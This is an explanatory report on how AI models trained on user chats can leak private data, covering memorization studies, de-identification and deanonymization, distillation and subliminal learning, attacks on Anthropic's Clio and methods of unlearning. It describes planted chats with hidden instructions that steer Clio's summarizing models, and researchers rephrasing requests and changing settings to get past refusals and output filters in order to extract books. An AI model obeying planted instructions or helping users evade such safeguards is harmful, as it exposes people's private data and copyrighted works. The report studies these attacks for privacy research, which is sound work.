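Direct training on preferences skips the reward model and adjusts the chatbot itself to make the preferred reply more likely. It leaked about as much ordinary code as imitation did, although Pappu and colleagues tested it on different models (Gemma 2B and 7B instead of the 1.8-billion-parameter Gemini Nano-1). The direct method trains on the text of the replies, while a reward model passes on a single score for each reply. Users therefore learn little from the statement "We only use your ratings" unless the company also names the method.

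Later reinforcement learning did not reliably erase what the model had memorized during imitation training. Of 319 memorized code examples, 43–47% remained memorized afterwards. How often the model reproduced the file paths depended on how strongly the training penalized it for drifting from its starting point. It reproduced them in about 55% of cases with a strong penalty, as often as before reinforcement learning, and in about 13% with a weak one.

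The low figures for reinforcement learning agree with Tan and colleagues' finding that it stored none of their two-digit secrets. But Pappu and colleagues rewarded the model for well-liked code and measured whether it could recite a prompt. Someone may still be able to detect that a problem was in the training set, which is the risk Zhao and colleagues designed their privacy guarantee to address. A recitation test would also fail to show that a model had earned rewards for rediscovering the mathematician's change of variables and now used it routinely.

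Reinforcement learning can also make it easier to extract secrets that a model memorized in earlier training. In *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026) rewarded three released models for correctly answering about 1,000 trivia questions, such as the birthdays of obscure people. None of the questions contained an email address. Before and after this training, they asked the models for the email addresses of 200 Enron employees, whose emails are public and were apparently in the models' original training data. They excluded addresses that follow the usual patterns, such as first name, dot, last name.

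| Model | Addresses recovered before | Addresses recovered after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 1 of 200 | 10 of 200 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 10 of 200 | 27 of 200 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) | 31 of 200 | 74 of 200 |

The models never produced any of 100 made-up addresses that the researchers used as a check, and about 82% of the addresses that DeepSeek listed freely were real both before and after the trivia training, so the models were not just guessing more. DeepSeek refused the request as often after the training as before, so a test of its willingness to give out personal data would have shown no change. The training seems to have made it better at retrieving rare facts in general, including private ones.

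Zhang and Mireshghallah report each model at the point in training where recall was highest, which makes the increase look somewhat larger than it would at a typical checkpoint. They tested one kind of secret from one company. Still, the result is a problem for any company that tests for leaks right after training on sessions and then continues with reinforcement learning, because a secret that the test failed to extract may become extractable later.

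### From strings to ideas

Most of these experiments used models with between 70 million and 20 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading chatbots are likely to be, and their results differ on the effect of size. The increase in leaked addresses was largest in Zhang and Mireshghallah's biggest model, but Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found no consistent effect of size if training stopped at the right moment. The percentages therefore can't be assumed to apply to ChatGPT or Claude. The comparisons between training methods are more likely to apply, because they follow from what each method trains the model to predict.

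A harder problem is that a canary differs from a proof idea such as the change of variables. Carlini and colleagues plant text that can't help the model with its task, and they define unintended memorization as the retention of such text. That definition excludes the change of variables, which does help. The idea's exposure is also undefined, because there is no list of a billion equally likely alternatives to rank it against.

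The planted chats in Wei and colleagues' models come somewhat closer. Each dialogue reflects an invented personality and is attached to a random username. The researchers chose this material because, in early trials, even small models trained on chat histories indirectly revealed what the speakers were like, leaking the meaning of the chats rather than their wording.

To test the mathematician's case, researchers could write a new lemma, plant it in a few realistic sessions, and train one model with those sessions and one without. They would then give both models problems that the lemma makes easy and count the solutions that use it, in any notation. If the rate were 2% without the sessions and 40% with them, the model trained on the sessions would have learned the idea, even if it could not recite any sentence from them. None of the experiments here did this. The test would also be hard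 to set up, because the model trained without the sessions must rarely find the lemma, and models now find many proofs by themselves.

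## Experiments on removing names, rewriting and summarizing sessions

The experiments with planted secrets trained models on text that contained the secret. A company can also change the sessions first by removing names, having a model write new examples, training a second model on the first one's output, or reducing a million sessions to a list of topics. These methods come closest to a literal reading of "keep the method, discard the data", so it matters how much of the data remains in their output.

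### What filters miss

De-identification filters work in two main ways. Some use a small model to mark every word that looks like a name, address or phone number, and then delete the marked words. Others ask a language model to rewrite the whole chat without personal information. Neither method is sure to find all of that information. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) reports that the makers of Presidio, a Microsoft tool that marks words, acknowledge this.

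Filters also look for identifiers, but much of what people want to keep private isn't one. WildChat is a public collection of about a million conversations with GPT models, gathered by offering people free access. *Privacy in the Era of Large Language Models* (More, 2025) reports that over 70% of the conversations contained sensitive information, often in places where detection tools failed, such as medical histories and job applications. Identifiers also turned up in unexpected places, such as requests to translate a text or edit code. The 70% figure describes what users type in and doesn't measure how much sensitive material a given filter would leave behind.

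Annamalai and colleagues tested filtering more directly. They used a model to write 100 invented medical chats, each with a patient's age, gender, symptoms and disease. Small language models then summarized each chat under an instruction to leave out personal information. The table gives the share of chats whose details survived in the summary:

| Model | Age | Gender | Symptoms | Disease |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
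| Claude Haiku 3 | 22% | 53% | 27% | 49% |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 2% | 53% | 42% | 39% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 35% | 57% | 51% | 51% |
| Qwen 3 (4B) | 44% | 63% | 92% | 73% |

Larger and newer models would probably do better. The instruction also gave names, addresses and phone numbers as examples and didn't mention diseases, so some of these count as misses only under a broader definition than the instruction suggested. That doesn't explain the failures in a second test, which used 100 coding chats that each contained a company's name and a password-like API key. The key appeared in 56% of the summaries, although the user had asked the model to keep it exactly as written.

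### Finding the author again

A text can reveal its author even if it contains no identifiers. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, selected 338 Hacker News forum users who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They summarized each user's posts, removed names, handles and links, and asked an AI agent with web search to find the person. The agent named the right person in 226 cases (67%) and the wrong one in 25, and gave no answer for the rest. Each search cost between $1 and $4. People who link to their real profiles are easier to find than most, so the rate for careful users would be lower.

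Lermen and colleagues also tested the agent on partly redacted interviews, published by Anthropic, in which 125 scientists described how they use AI. They ran it on 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. The agent named 11 of them, and the team judged nine of the names correct but could not confirm this. An earlier attack on the same interviews had worked by matching the scientists' descriptions of their projects to published papers.

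The mathematician faces the same problem. Perhaps a dozen people in the world work on the inequality, which stays in the text after a filter deletes the mathematician's name. Once the proof is published, anyone with the old chat can match it to the proof. The risk comes mainly from people who can read the filtered text, such as contractors or a thief, since someone who only uses the trained model would have to extract the text first. Researchers have paid fairly little attention to such inferences. Mireshghallah and Li sorted 1,322 AI privacy papers from leading conferences and found that 92% dealt with leaks of training data or with protecting stored chats.

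### Trade secrets in data without names

A session still contains its author's idea even if nobody can identify the author, so OpenAI's remark that de-identified data might have helped to improve its models did little to calm mathematicians. Businesses have the same worry. In *Customer data for AI use*, Evan Brown (2026) imagines a manufacturer that gives an AI vendor twenty years of failure records, quality reports and repair manuals. The vendor removes employees' names, customer identifiers and serial numbers, and trains on the rest.

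A rule that predicts machine failures three weeks ahead from a certain combination of vibration, temperature and maintenance history would help a competitor much more than a record that one machine failed at 3:17 on a Tuesday. If the vendor's shared model learns that rule, the competitor can benefit from it without seeing a document. Brown calls this a "knowledge leak" and adds that a contract requiring the vendor to delete the records doesn't remove what the model has already learned from them.

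Pooling the records can make the problem worse, because the rule is easier to see in ten thousand records than in one. Differential privacy would not help if it protected one record at a time, since such training preserves patterns shared across records, and the rule is one of them. The guarantee would have to cover everything from one customer. Brown's example is hypothetical, but companies do trade in such data. He points to Google's proposed purchase of an airline's de-identified business records, including years of internal communications, which Google has said could be useful for training AI.

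### Rewriting sessions into new examples

A company can also train on synthetic text instead of the sessions. It can show a model a session and ask for a new exercise on the same subject. The medical summaries are a simple case of this method, and they show that asking a model to leave out private details works only some of the time. The other method is to train a generator, a model that learns from many sessions and then writes new ones. Like any other model, the generator can memorize parts of its training data, and it may copy them into the synthetic text.

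If the company trains the generator with DP, the privacy guarantee also covers the synthetic text and any model later trained on it. Using an ordinary model to rewrite sessions one at a time provides no such guarantee, no matter how carefully the prompt is written.

A generator trained with strict differential privacy will hardly ever write an exercise about a trick it saw in only one session. But an ordinary rewriter can turn the mathematician's chat into a clear exercise with a worked solution, which may teach the change of variables better than the chat itself.

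### Training a second model on the first one's output

In distillation, a "student" model learns to imitate a "teacher". The student may train on text that the teacher wrote, or on the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token, which carry more information. A company could train a teacher on private sessions and release only the student, hoping that the student has not learned the secrets in those sessions.

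For word-for-word memorization, that hope has some support. Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, trained a 12-billion-parameter teacher on a million web passages. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter student to match the teacher's probabilities on the same passages and, for comparison, trained another model of that size in the ordinary way. Given the first 50 tokens of a passage, the teacher completed the next 50 exactly for 0.33% of passages, the ordinary small model for 0.17%, and the student for 0.07%.

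The teacher had memorized 1,955 passages that the ordinary small model had not, and the student memorized only 18 of them. When a student trained on text the teacher had written, the number rose to 50, though the overall rate stayed at 0.07%. Nearly all the passages the students memorized were repetitive and predictable. Borkar and colleagues explain that ordinary training pushes a small model to give high probability to text it can't really predict, whereas a student that matches the teacher's probabilities can remain uncertain.

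The teacher wrote its text as continuations of real passages, much as a company might feed users' prompts to one model and train the next on the replies. 50 is therefore a useful figure for synthetic text without DP, but it counts only exact copies, not cases where the student learned what a passage meant. Borkar and colleagues also mention an earlier study of translation models in which students did typically inherit what their teachers had memorized.

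In a simpler setting, a student can even learn data it never saw. Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, gave teachers random data with no pattern to learn, so a teacher could succeed only by memorizing. Students trained on the teacher's probabilities for some items did better than chance on the others, and in some cases got all of them right. With enough of these probabilities, the student in effect reconstructed the teacher. This is a reason to be careful about releasing a model's full probabilities, but it doesn't show that secrets a chatbot had memorized would pass to its successor in the same way.

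### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Filtering the teacher's output for private content may not be enough. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an effect they named subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, then have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything but numbers and train a student model on the rest. The student then often says cats when asked for its favorite animal.

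*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that the effect is most consistent when both models derive from the same original model. Cloud and colleagues did not find it when the teacher was GPT-4.1 and the student was a Qwen model. This does little to reassure the mathematician, because a company's next model may well derive from the same original as the model that writes its training text.

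Skills can pass this way as well as tastes. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues trained a teacher in an arbitrary skill, predicting the output of a small neural network with random weights. The teacher then continued lists of words and answered everyday questions, and the researchers removed anything with digits or words related to the task. When a student trained on the teacher's probabilities for this text, its predictions explained 38% of the variation in the network's output, compared with 92% for the teacher's predictions and 27% for a simple linear formula. The predictions of a student trained only on the teacher's words explained none of the variation, although this student learned to answer with four numbers, which the untrained model almost never did.

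Training on text alone strengthened a skill that the student already had. A teacher good at counting letters answered 11,000 unrelated questions. Training on those answers raised the student's letter-counting accuracy from 27% to 44%, and to 60% in a variant experiment. Training on an ordinary model's answers left it at 27%.

Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. In their tests it disappeared when they trained all of the student's weights instead of a small LoRA adapter. It also mostly disappeared when the instructions at the top of the conversation differed between training and testing. One student named wolves in about 50% of its answers with its training instructions but in only 13% with no instructions, which is close to the 9% for an untrained model. Dubiński and colleagues also used adapters, so their results don't show whether the effect persists when all of the weights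 are trained.

In all these experiments, the teacher passed on tastes, habits or skills that shaped everything it wrote. The teacher in the network task needed 50,000 examples to learn its skill. To be passed on the same way, a lemma from one session would have to affect text about other subjects, which seems much harder. If an older model has learned the change of variables, its successor is far more likely to learn it from a solution that explicitly uses it than from text about other subjects.

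### Secrets that show in ordinary replies

If a company trains only on the chatbot's replies, after checking that they repeat nothing private, those replies can still depend on secrets, because the model computes each one from everything in its context. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, measured how much an outsider could learn about a secret from such replies. They gave eight commercial models a random number and told them to keep it confidential. Then they asked for harmless things, such as a list of numbers of the same length.

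To read the replies, an attacker asks the same public model for many such lists, using secrets the attacker chose, and then trains a small model to predict the secret's digits from the lists. In the test, this recovered every two-digit secret with Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For four-digit secrets, it got 82% exactly right with Opus and 44% with Gemini, but did no better than chance with GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast.

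The most likely explanation is that the models avoid writing the number they must protect, and its absence reveals it. Other numbers in the same context did not leak. With Opus, a long and emphatic secrecy instruction made the leak much worse, while casual wording reduced the attack's success rate to chance.

Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, did something similar with open models, where the attacker has the weights. They hid a four-digit PIN in the instructions to Qwen3-8B and asked for lists of ten random even numbers. For each candidate PIN $s$, they computed how probable the observed lists $y^{(i)}$ would be if the instructions had contained $s$, and chose the best:

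$$\hat{s} = \arg\max_s \sum_i \frac{1}{T_i}\log p\big(y^{(i)} \mid s\big)$$

Here $T_i$ is the number of tokens in list $i$. About 20 lists were enough to identify 24 of 50 PINs exactly, each one of 10,000 possibilities, even after the researchers discarded every list that contained the PIN or a near-copy. Detection was much worse when a different model computed the probabilities.

Neither study trained a new chatbot on the replies, so neither shows that a chatbot would pick up such traces in training. The experiment with cats comes closer to showing this. The teacher's love of cats existed only in its instructions, which are part of the context, yet the student acquired it by training on the teacher's lists of numbers. So information in a context can reach a new model through replies that look unrelated. But Nief and colleagues' version took about 10,000 replies, all written under the same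 instruction, and one session supplies perhaps a few dozen.

The attacks on numbers also needed a secret of known length that the model had been told to protect, and open-ended requests leaked almost nothing. Ordinary prose can still leak a little. Fairoze and colleagues put random selections of one user's stored memories into the context of Claude Opus 4.6 and gave it everyday writing tasks. A trained classifier detected the presence of a given memory 64% of the time, with a false alarm rate of about 32%. A model that only checked the replies for mentions of the memory detected it 8% of the time, with a false alarm rate of 2%.

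For the mathematician, these hidden traces are probably a minor risk compared with a reply that restates the proof. But because of them, a company can't establish that its training replies are independent of what users typed just by reading the replies and finding nothing private.

### Clio and an attack on it

Aggregate analysis discards the most. Anthropic's tool Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, turns large numbers of chats into short descriptions of what people use Claude for:

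1. **Summarize.** A small model describes each chat, leaving out personal information.
2. **Group.** Software sorts the descriptions by similarity and drops groups with too few chats or users.
3. **Describe.** A larger model reads a sample from each group and writes a title and two sentences.
4. **Check.** Another model grades each result for privacy from 1 to 5, and Clio removes those with a 1 or 2.

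Anthropic says it has tested Clio extensively and confirmed that its output contains "no identifiable private information". None of Clio's safeguards comes with a mathematical guarantee.

Annamalai and colleagues built an attack on this design. Suppose an attacker knows someone's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn their disease. If the smallest permitted group is 50 chats, the attacker submits 49 copies of a chat that mentions the same details. If Clio groups them with the target's chat, the group reaches 50 and Clio describes it. The planted chats also contain hidden instructions for the models to include the target's disease in the description.

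They ran this on their own copy of Clio, without its final check, using 1,000 WildChat conversations and the invented medical chats. With Claude models, the attack found the disease for at most 39% of targets, compared with 22% for a model that guessed from the known details. With Qwen models, the attack found it for up to 81%. An attacker who answered only when a description named a disease was always right with Claude models, but gave no answer for 83% of targets.

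The final check would not have helped. Across all the model families, it approved each of the 163 descriptions from which the attack had extracted a disease, and gave more than half of them the top grade. One reason it gave was that age and gender are common information.

A larger pool of chats does protect people. With 100,000 chats and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the attack worked on only 2% of targets with Claude models, and the real Clio handles millions. But those 2% had no way of knowing they were exposed. Anthropic told the researchers it was exploring better filters and restricted access.

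In spring 2026 it nevertheless let three outside institutions run studies through the tool, and Anthropic says it hopes to expand the program. It also published the exact outputs that the institutions received. An outside audit reported that its testers could not re-identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit didn't consider outsiders who plant chats. (One of them, Kairouz, also helped to design a competing system at Google.)

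A rival could try the same attack on the mathematician, using 49 chats about the inequality and an instruction to state the method used. No one has published a test of extracting a proof idea this way. In a small field, a description can also reveal too much without any attack. The description "Users check proofs of blow-up under smooth forces" contains no names, but a specialist reading it in August 2026 would have known who was working on the problem and that they were making progress. Two coauthors with 25 chats each would meet a minimum of 50 chats, so the minimum number of users matters more.

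### Summaries with differential privacy

In *Urania*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) redesigned the process to give a DP guarantee. Their system groups the chats with a DP method, adds noise to each group's size, and skips groups whose noisy size is too small. A language model then chooses up to five keywords for each sampled chat from a fixed list of about 200. The system counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts, and keeps the most frequent. The model that writes the final description receives only these keywords, not the chats.

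Even if the model that picks the keywords makes a mistake or follows a planted instruction, it can pass on only words from the list. The change of variables has no way through unless it already has a common name. Annamalai and colleagues tested a worst case in which the list consisted of the possible diseases. The table shows how often the attacker was right when willing to give an answer:

| System | Claude | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
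| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clio | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Urania, $\varepsilon = 50$ | 65% | 71% | 58% | 100% |
| Urania, $\varepsilon = 25$ | 48% | 15% | 35% | 51% |

These values of $\varepsilon$ are far too high to give a meaningful guarantee, since $e^{25}$ is about 72 billion. The improvement at $\varepsilon = 25$ came from noise that sometimes put the wrong disease in a description. A realistic setting would use much more noise. The guarantee also covers only one conversation at a time.

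Urania's descriptions cover fewer topics than those of a system without DP, though evaluators preferred them in some comparisons. Google has since used Urania on real data, in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM image generation and editing?* (2026). According to Annamalai and colleagues, OpenAI's usage studies apply a similar restriction by sorting filtered chats into fixed categories and publishing only totals over at least 100 users. Fixed categories can reveal less private information than free text, but a rare combination of categories can still identify someone.

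Companies can use such totals to improve a model without training on any chat. Willison quotes an Anthropic employee who describes this while discussing efforts to make Claude refuse fewer harmless requests. The company looked at the topics of users' conversations, then hired people to write examples on those topics and generated synthetic ones. A technique that exists only in the mathematician's chat can't reach the model this way unless a hired writer also discovers it.

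## Training data recovered from released models

Researchers have recovered contact details, code and nearly complete novels from models that millions of people have used. All the text they could confirm as training data was public, and much of it appears in many places on the web. There is far less evidence about text that one person typed into a chatbot once.

### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Carlini and colleagues attacked GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They prompted it with short pieces of web text, picked out outputs that looked memorized, and searched for them on Google. ICLE's *LLMs Are Not Databases*, a brief from a law and economics think tank, reports 604 confirmed examples of memorized text among more than 600,000 generated texts, or about 0.1%.

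That percentage is partly due to slow checking by hand. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues automated the check in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023). They combined four public training sets into nine terabytes of text and counted an output as memorized only if at least 50 tokens in a row matched that text exactly. A billion tokens of GPT-2 output contained more than 165,000 distinct memorized 50-token sequences. Some of these probably overlap, but the earlier count was clearly far too low.

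ChatGPT seemed much safer at first. Only 0.02% of the tokens from GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of its models at the time, were in passages that matched web text, compared with 0.85% for a related model that OpenAI had not tuned for chat. Then the team found a repetitive request that made the model stop responding in its chat style and emit training data about 150 times as often. For $200, they recovered more than 10,000 examples, the longest over 4,000 characters. Of 15,000 outputs they checked for personal details, 16.9% contained real ones that matched web text, including an email signature with the person's contact information.

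Training OpenAI's model to chat had hidden the memorized text without removing it. Nasr and colleagues told OpenAI about the flaw in August 2023 and gave it 90 days before they published. Their attack did not work on the other companies' models they tried. But *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes two attacks that undo a model's chat training. The attacks recovered thousands of training examples from popular proprietary models.

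### Whole books

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to recover 13 books from four commercial models in the late summer of 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book, asked it to continue, and then kept asking for more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the team submitted many slightly altered versions of the request until one worked. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words, in the right order. These are the results for the first Harry Potter book:

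| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage | Cost of the continuation requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

The settings differed between models, so the table doesn't rank them by risk. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also produced at least 94% of three other books, but most attempts recovered less than 10%. As a control, the team used a novel published in July 2025, after the models' training data ended, and none of the models could continue even its opening.

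Ahmed and colleagues notified the companies in September 2025. Ninety days later, the procedure still worked on some of the systems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Anthropic's app by then, though the researchers do not say why. All four models now have successors, which may leak more training data or less.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, had earlier tested 200 books on 14 models whose weights anyone can download. Most of the models had memorized little of most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorized almost all of the first Harry Potter book and *1984*. Cooper and colleagues were writing with copyright lawsuits in mind, which concern particular works, and they point out that earlier research mostly reported averages. The same problem applies to the mathematician, because a model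 with a low average rate of extraction can still have memorized one particular text completely.

Searching for matching text can also miss a lot of what a model reproduces in different words. GPT-4.1 produced no passage from *A Game of Thrones* long enough to count as a match, but in its version a pale figure steps out of the trees and confronts a young knight, as in the book. Ahmed and colleagues did not study such passages systematically, and the model could have learned the plot from summaries on the web. Still, a mathematician with an unpublished proof has more to lose from a leak of its ideas than from a leak of its exact wording.

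### How many tries it takes

The standard extraction test takes only the model's single most likely continuation and records a yes or a no. But chatbots usually choose each token partly at random, so someone who asks again may get a different answer. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) therefore measures how many tries an ordinary user would need. If the model produces the passage with probability $p$ on each try, the chance that it appears at least once in $n$ independent tries is

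$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, turn this around to give the number of tries needed for a chance of at least $P$:

$$n \ge \frac{\log(1-P)}{\log(1-p)}$$

A researcher with access to the model's token probabilities can calculate $p$ without generating any text, by multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in the passage. Cooper and colleagues did this for overlapping stretches of 100 tokens throughout each book, using the first 50 as the prompt and the last 50 as the target. They counted a stretch as memorized if $p$ was at least 0.1%. Meeting that threshold requires an average probability of about 87% per token, which text the model has not memorized almost never reaches. For one sentence from *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 30B had a $p$ of about 35%, so a user would need fewer than three tries on average to get the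 sentence.

Suppose the mathematician's change of variables takes 50 tokens to state, and a model trained on the session produces those exact tokens 0.1% of the time when given the preceding text. A single try would almost certainly fail to recover them. The chance of recovering them at least once rises to $1-0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%, with 1,000 tries and to 95% with about 3,000. At $50 per million output tokens, the rate behind Willison's estimate for GPT-6 Astra, 3,000 replies of 50 tokens would cost $7.50.

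Longer passages are much harder to extract. If the full argument takes 200 tokens and the model predicts them equally well, $p$ falls to $10^{-12}$, and a million tries would have only a one in a million chance of producing it. The key sentence might therefore be easy to extract from a model that would almost never output the full argument.

The rival would also need a suitable opening and would have to recognize the right answer among 3,000 replies. Recognizing it is hard for someone seeking a phone number, because a wrong number looks just like a right one. It is easier with a proof, because the rival can check whether each suggestion works. The idea is also useful in any wording, so the rival is more likely to get it than those exact 50 tokens.

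Diffusion language models fill in blanks throughout a text over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. In matched tests by Luo and colleagues, they leaked substantially less personal information than left-to-right models, though they leaked more when they filled in fewer blanks per round.

### What output filters hide

Companies also use filters, separate programs that check a reply before the user sees it. During the book experiments, Gemini's system sometimes returned an empty reply with a link to a page about guardrails against reciting copyrighted material. Ahmed and colleagues got around this by changing their settings and the wording of their requests. With Claude, limiting the length of each reply was enough to avoid refusals.

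GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter of a book. When the researchers restarted from the openings of later chapters and retried refused requests, they found more memorized text. They stress that a refusal shows only that their procedure failed at that point.

A filter doesn't change the weights, so anyone who finds a request the filter doesn't catch can still get the memorized text. If the company releases the weights or someone steals them, the filter no longer applies. Filters that compare replies with known text also miss paraphrases and translations.

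A company can block passages from a novel by comparing the model's replies with the novel. Blocking the mathematician's lemma in the same way would require keeping a copy of it, which conflicts with a promise to discard the private session. Filters can detect passwords and phone numbers by their typical format, but an unpublished proof idea doesn't have one.

### Data from the later stages of training

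The books and web pages came mostly from pretraining, whereas companies usually add user sessions in later stages of training. The closest evidence on those stages is *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025), which studied models whose makers publish their training data.

In the later stages of training, special markers show where each user or model turn begins. Researchers gave OLMo 2, a 13-billion-parameter model, little more than the marker that opens a user's turn and let it write. It typically invented a user's message and then answered it. They repeated this a million times and searched for the closest match to each result among the 939,000 examples that OLMo 2 had learned to imitate.

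Barbero and colleagues judged how close a model's outputs were to its training data with an embedding model, which converts each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. One output repeated a multiple-choice arithmetic question from the training data, with the same answer and working but different wrong options. It scored 0.99 for similarity in meaning but only 0.70 for similarity in spelling, below the usual cutoff of 0.9. They estimate that matching by spelling finds at most a tenth of what they could recover.

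The exact copies are more convincing than the near matches, because the 0.95 cutoff was a judgment call and school-style arithmetic questions often resemble one another by chance. Running the same search on a model never trained on these examples would show how many of the matches are coincidences.

Some of these copies came from reinforcement learning, where earlier experiments had found very little recitation. A 7-billion-parameter model called Open-Reasoner-Zero wrote out training questions word for word, then added its own reasoning and the correct answer. For some questions, reinforcement learning had raised the probability of the model producing the question in a single try from about $10^{-11}$ to $10^{-5}$. Over the 100,000 samples the team generated, that would raise the chance of seeing such a question from one in a million to 63%. Barbero and colleagues do not know why this happens,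 since the training rewards answers, not repeating questions. A model might therefore learn to recite the statement of the mathematician's lemma even if the company used the lemma only as a practice problem.

The recovered text was also useful for training. A smaller OLMo 2 model trained on about 930,000 extracted examples scored 78% on school word problems, against 74% for one trained on the originals. It did worse on competition mathematics (17% against 21%) and much worse at following precise instructions (50% against 66%). A rival that trains a model on a chatbot's output may therefore be training partly on the sessions used to train the chatbot.

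The attack does not directly apply to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, because the companies' software inserts the markers. Barbero and colleagues think an attacker might be able to imitate the markers, but they did not try it.

### What models produce about ordinary people

A model can reveal something about a person without reproducing text from its training data. In *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, Staufer and Morehouse (2026) describe LMP2, a tool they built to let people check what a model associates with their name. In their main test, 303 adults in the European Union entered their full names and chose which of 50 facts to test. The tool prompted GPT-4o to complete several differently worded sentences about each fact, and the participants judged the results.

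| Fact | Top answer correct |
| --- | --- |
| Sex or gender | 94% |
| Number of people killed | 7 of 8 |
| Native language | 77% |
| Eye color | 72% |
| Place of residence | 29% |
| Occupation | 7% |
| Date of birth | 4% |
| Medical condition | 0 of 9 |
| Phone number | 0 of 4 |

The second row shows that a correct answer can be weak evidence that a model memorized someone's data. In separate tests, models gave "0" as the number of a person's victims about 80% of the time, which is right for almost everybody. A person's name can also help a model guess. GPT-4o was right 50% of the time about people who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background, and 28% of the time about people who thought it did not.

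Staufer and Morehouse offer two reasons to think the model was not just guessing. First, it was right about 61% of the facts that participants had seen or put online, but only 32% of the others. However, the facts most often online include gender and native language, which are also the easiest to guess. Second, the model did fairly well on less common traits, such as blue eyes, where always guessing the most common answer would fail. But the tool's requests included the first two letters of the true answer, mixed in with 20 random letter pairs, and "bl" is a strong hint that the answer is "blue".

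The evidence that models memorized personal facts is much stronger for famous people. GPT-4o and GPT-5 gave famous people's full dates of birth with at least 83% precision, while a random guess would be right less than once in 35,000 times. For everyone else, guesswork and inference explain the results at least as well as memory does. The most worrying facts are almost untested, because fewer than 3% of participants chose to check their phone number or a medical condition.

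In *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits*, Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues (2026) conclude that we cannot tell from a model's correct answer where the answer came from. The model may have memorized a record, combined scattered clues, inferred the fact from a name, or relied on what is true of most people. Likewise, if a model explains the change of variables, we cannot tell from the explanation where it came from.

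### Private sessions and one-off text

None of these studies confirmed the extraction of a private session from ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, but none was a good test for it. Nasr and colleagues checked outputs against public web text, so a private chat among those outputs would not have matched. Only the company or the person who typed the chat could have recognized it.

A stranger's conversation can also leak without coming from the model's weights. A thief may publish a company's logs, a search engine may index a link that a user shared, or a caching fault may send one user's stored page to another. These leaks usually reveal the complete, exact conversation, perhaps with its title and date. To show that a session came from the weights, someone would have to get it from the model with web search and memory files switched off, and rule out any public copy that the model could have trained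 on.

ICLE argues that models are unlikely to reproduce one-off details about private individuals, because extraction mostly yields repetitive or highly predictable text. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) adds that models often conflate rarely mentioned people, which makes details unique to any one of them harder to reconstruct. This fits most of the evidence on recitation. The recovered novels exist in many copies, and repetition also made planted secrets much easier to extract.

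But ICLE's low percentages are averages over ordinary text, and they depend on how hard the researchers tried to extract training data. Nasr and colleagues recovered about 590,000 distinct training sequences from a billion tokens of output from GPT-Neo 6B, an open model, and more than 30 million when they generated 500 billion tokens. ChatGPT initially appeared 50 times more private than any earlier model, but they recovered more of its training data after changing the request.

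A failed attempt to extract a text is therefore weak evidence that the weights don't contain it. If a model produces the mathematician's key sentence once in a million tries on average, a tester who tries a thousand times will miss it 99.9% of the time, and one who tries a million times has a 63% chance of seeing it.

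## Experiments on making a model forget

Suppose the mathematician finds out that a company trained a model on the chat with the change of variables, and asks the company to make the model forget it. Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never trained on chosen data. Retraining from scratch without the data certainly works, but methods that take less computation work only partly.

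### Retraining without the data

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, give a strict definition. Let $A(D)$ again be the distribution over models that training on data $D$ produces, and let $U$ be a procedure that removes session $s$ from a trained model. Unlearning is exact if

$$U(A(D), s) = A(D \setminus \{s\})$$

so that the resulting models have the same distribution as models that never trained on $s$. This is zero influence, achieved after the fact. A company can promise it because it gives up whatever the session taught the model. (Differential privacy doesn't meet this definition, since it limits influence in advance without bringing it to zero.) The definition compares distributions because training is random. Two different data sets can even lead to the same weights, which is why the weights alone can't prove that a company has unlearned anything.

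Retraining from scratch satisfies the definition, but it costs about as much as the original training. Bourtoule and colleagues reduce the cost with a method called SISA, which a company has to set up before it trains:

1. **Shard.** Split the training data into equal parts, with each example in only one of them.
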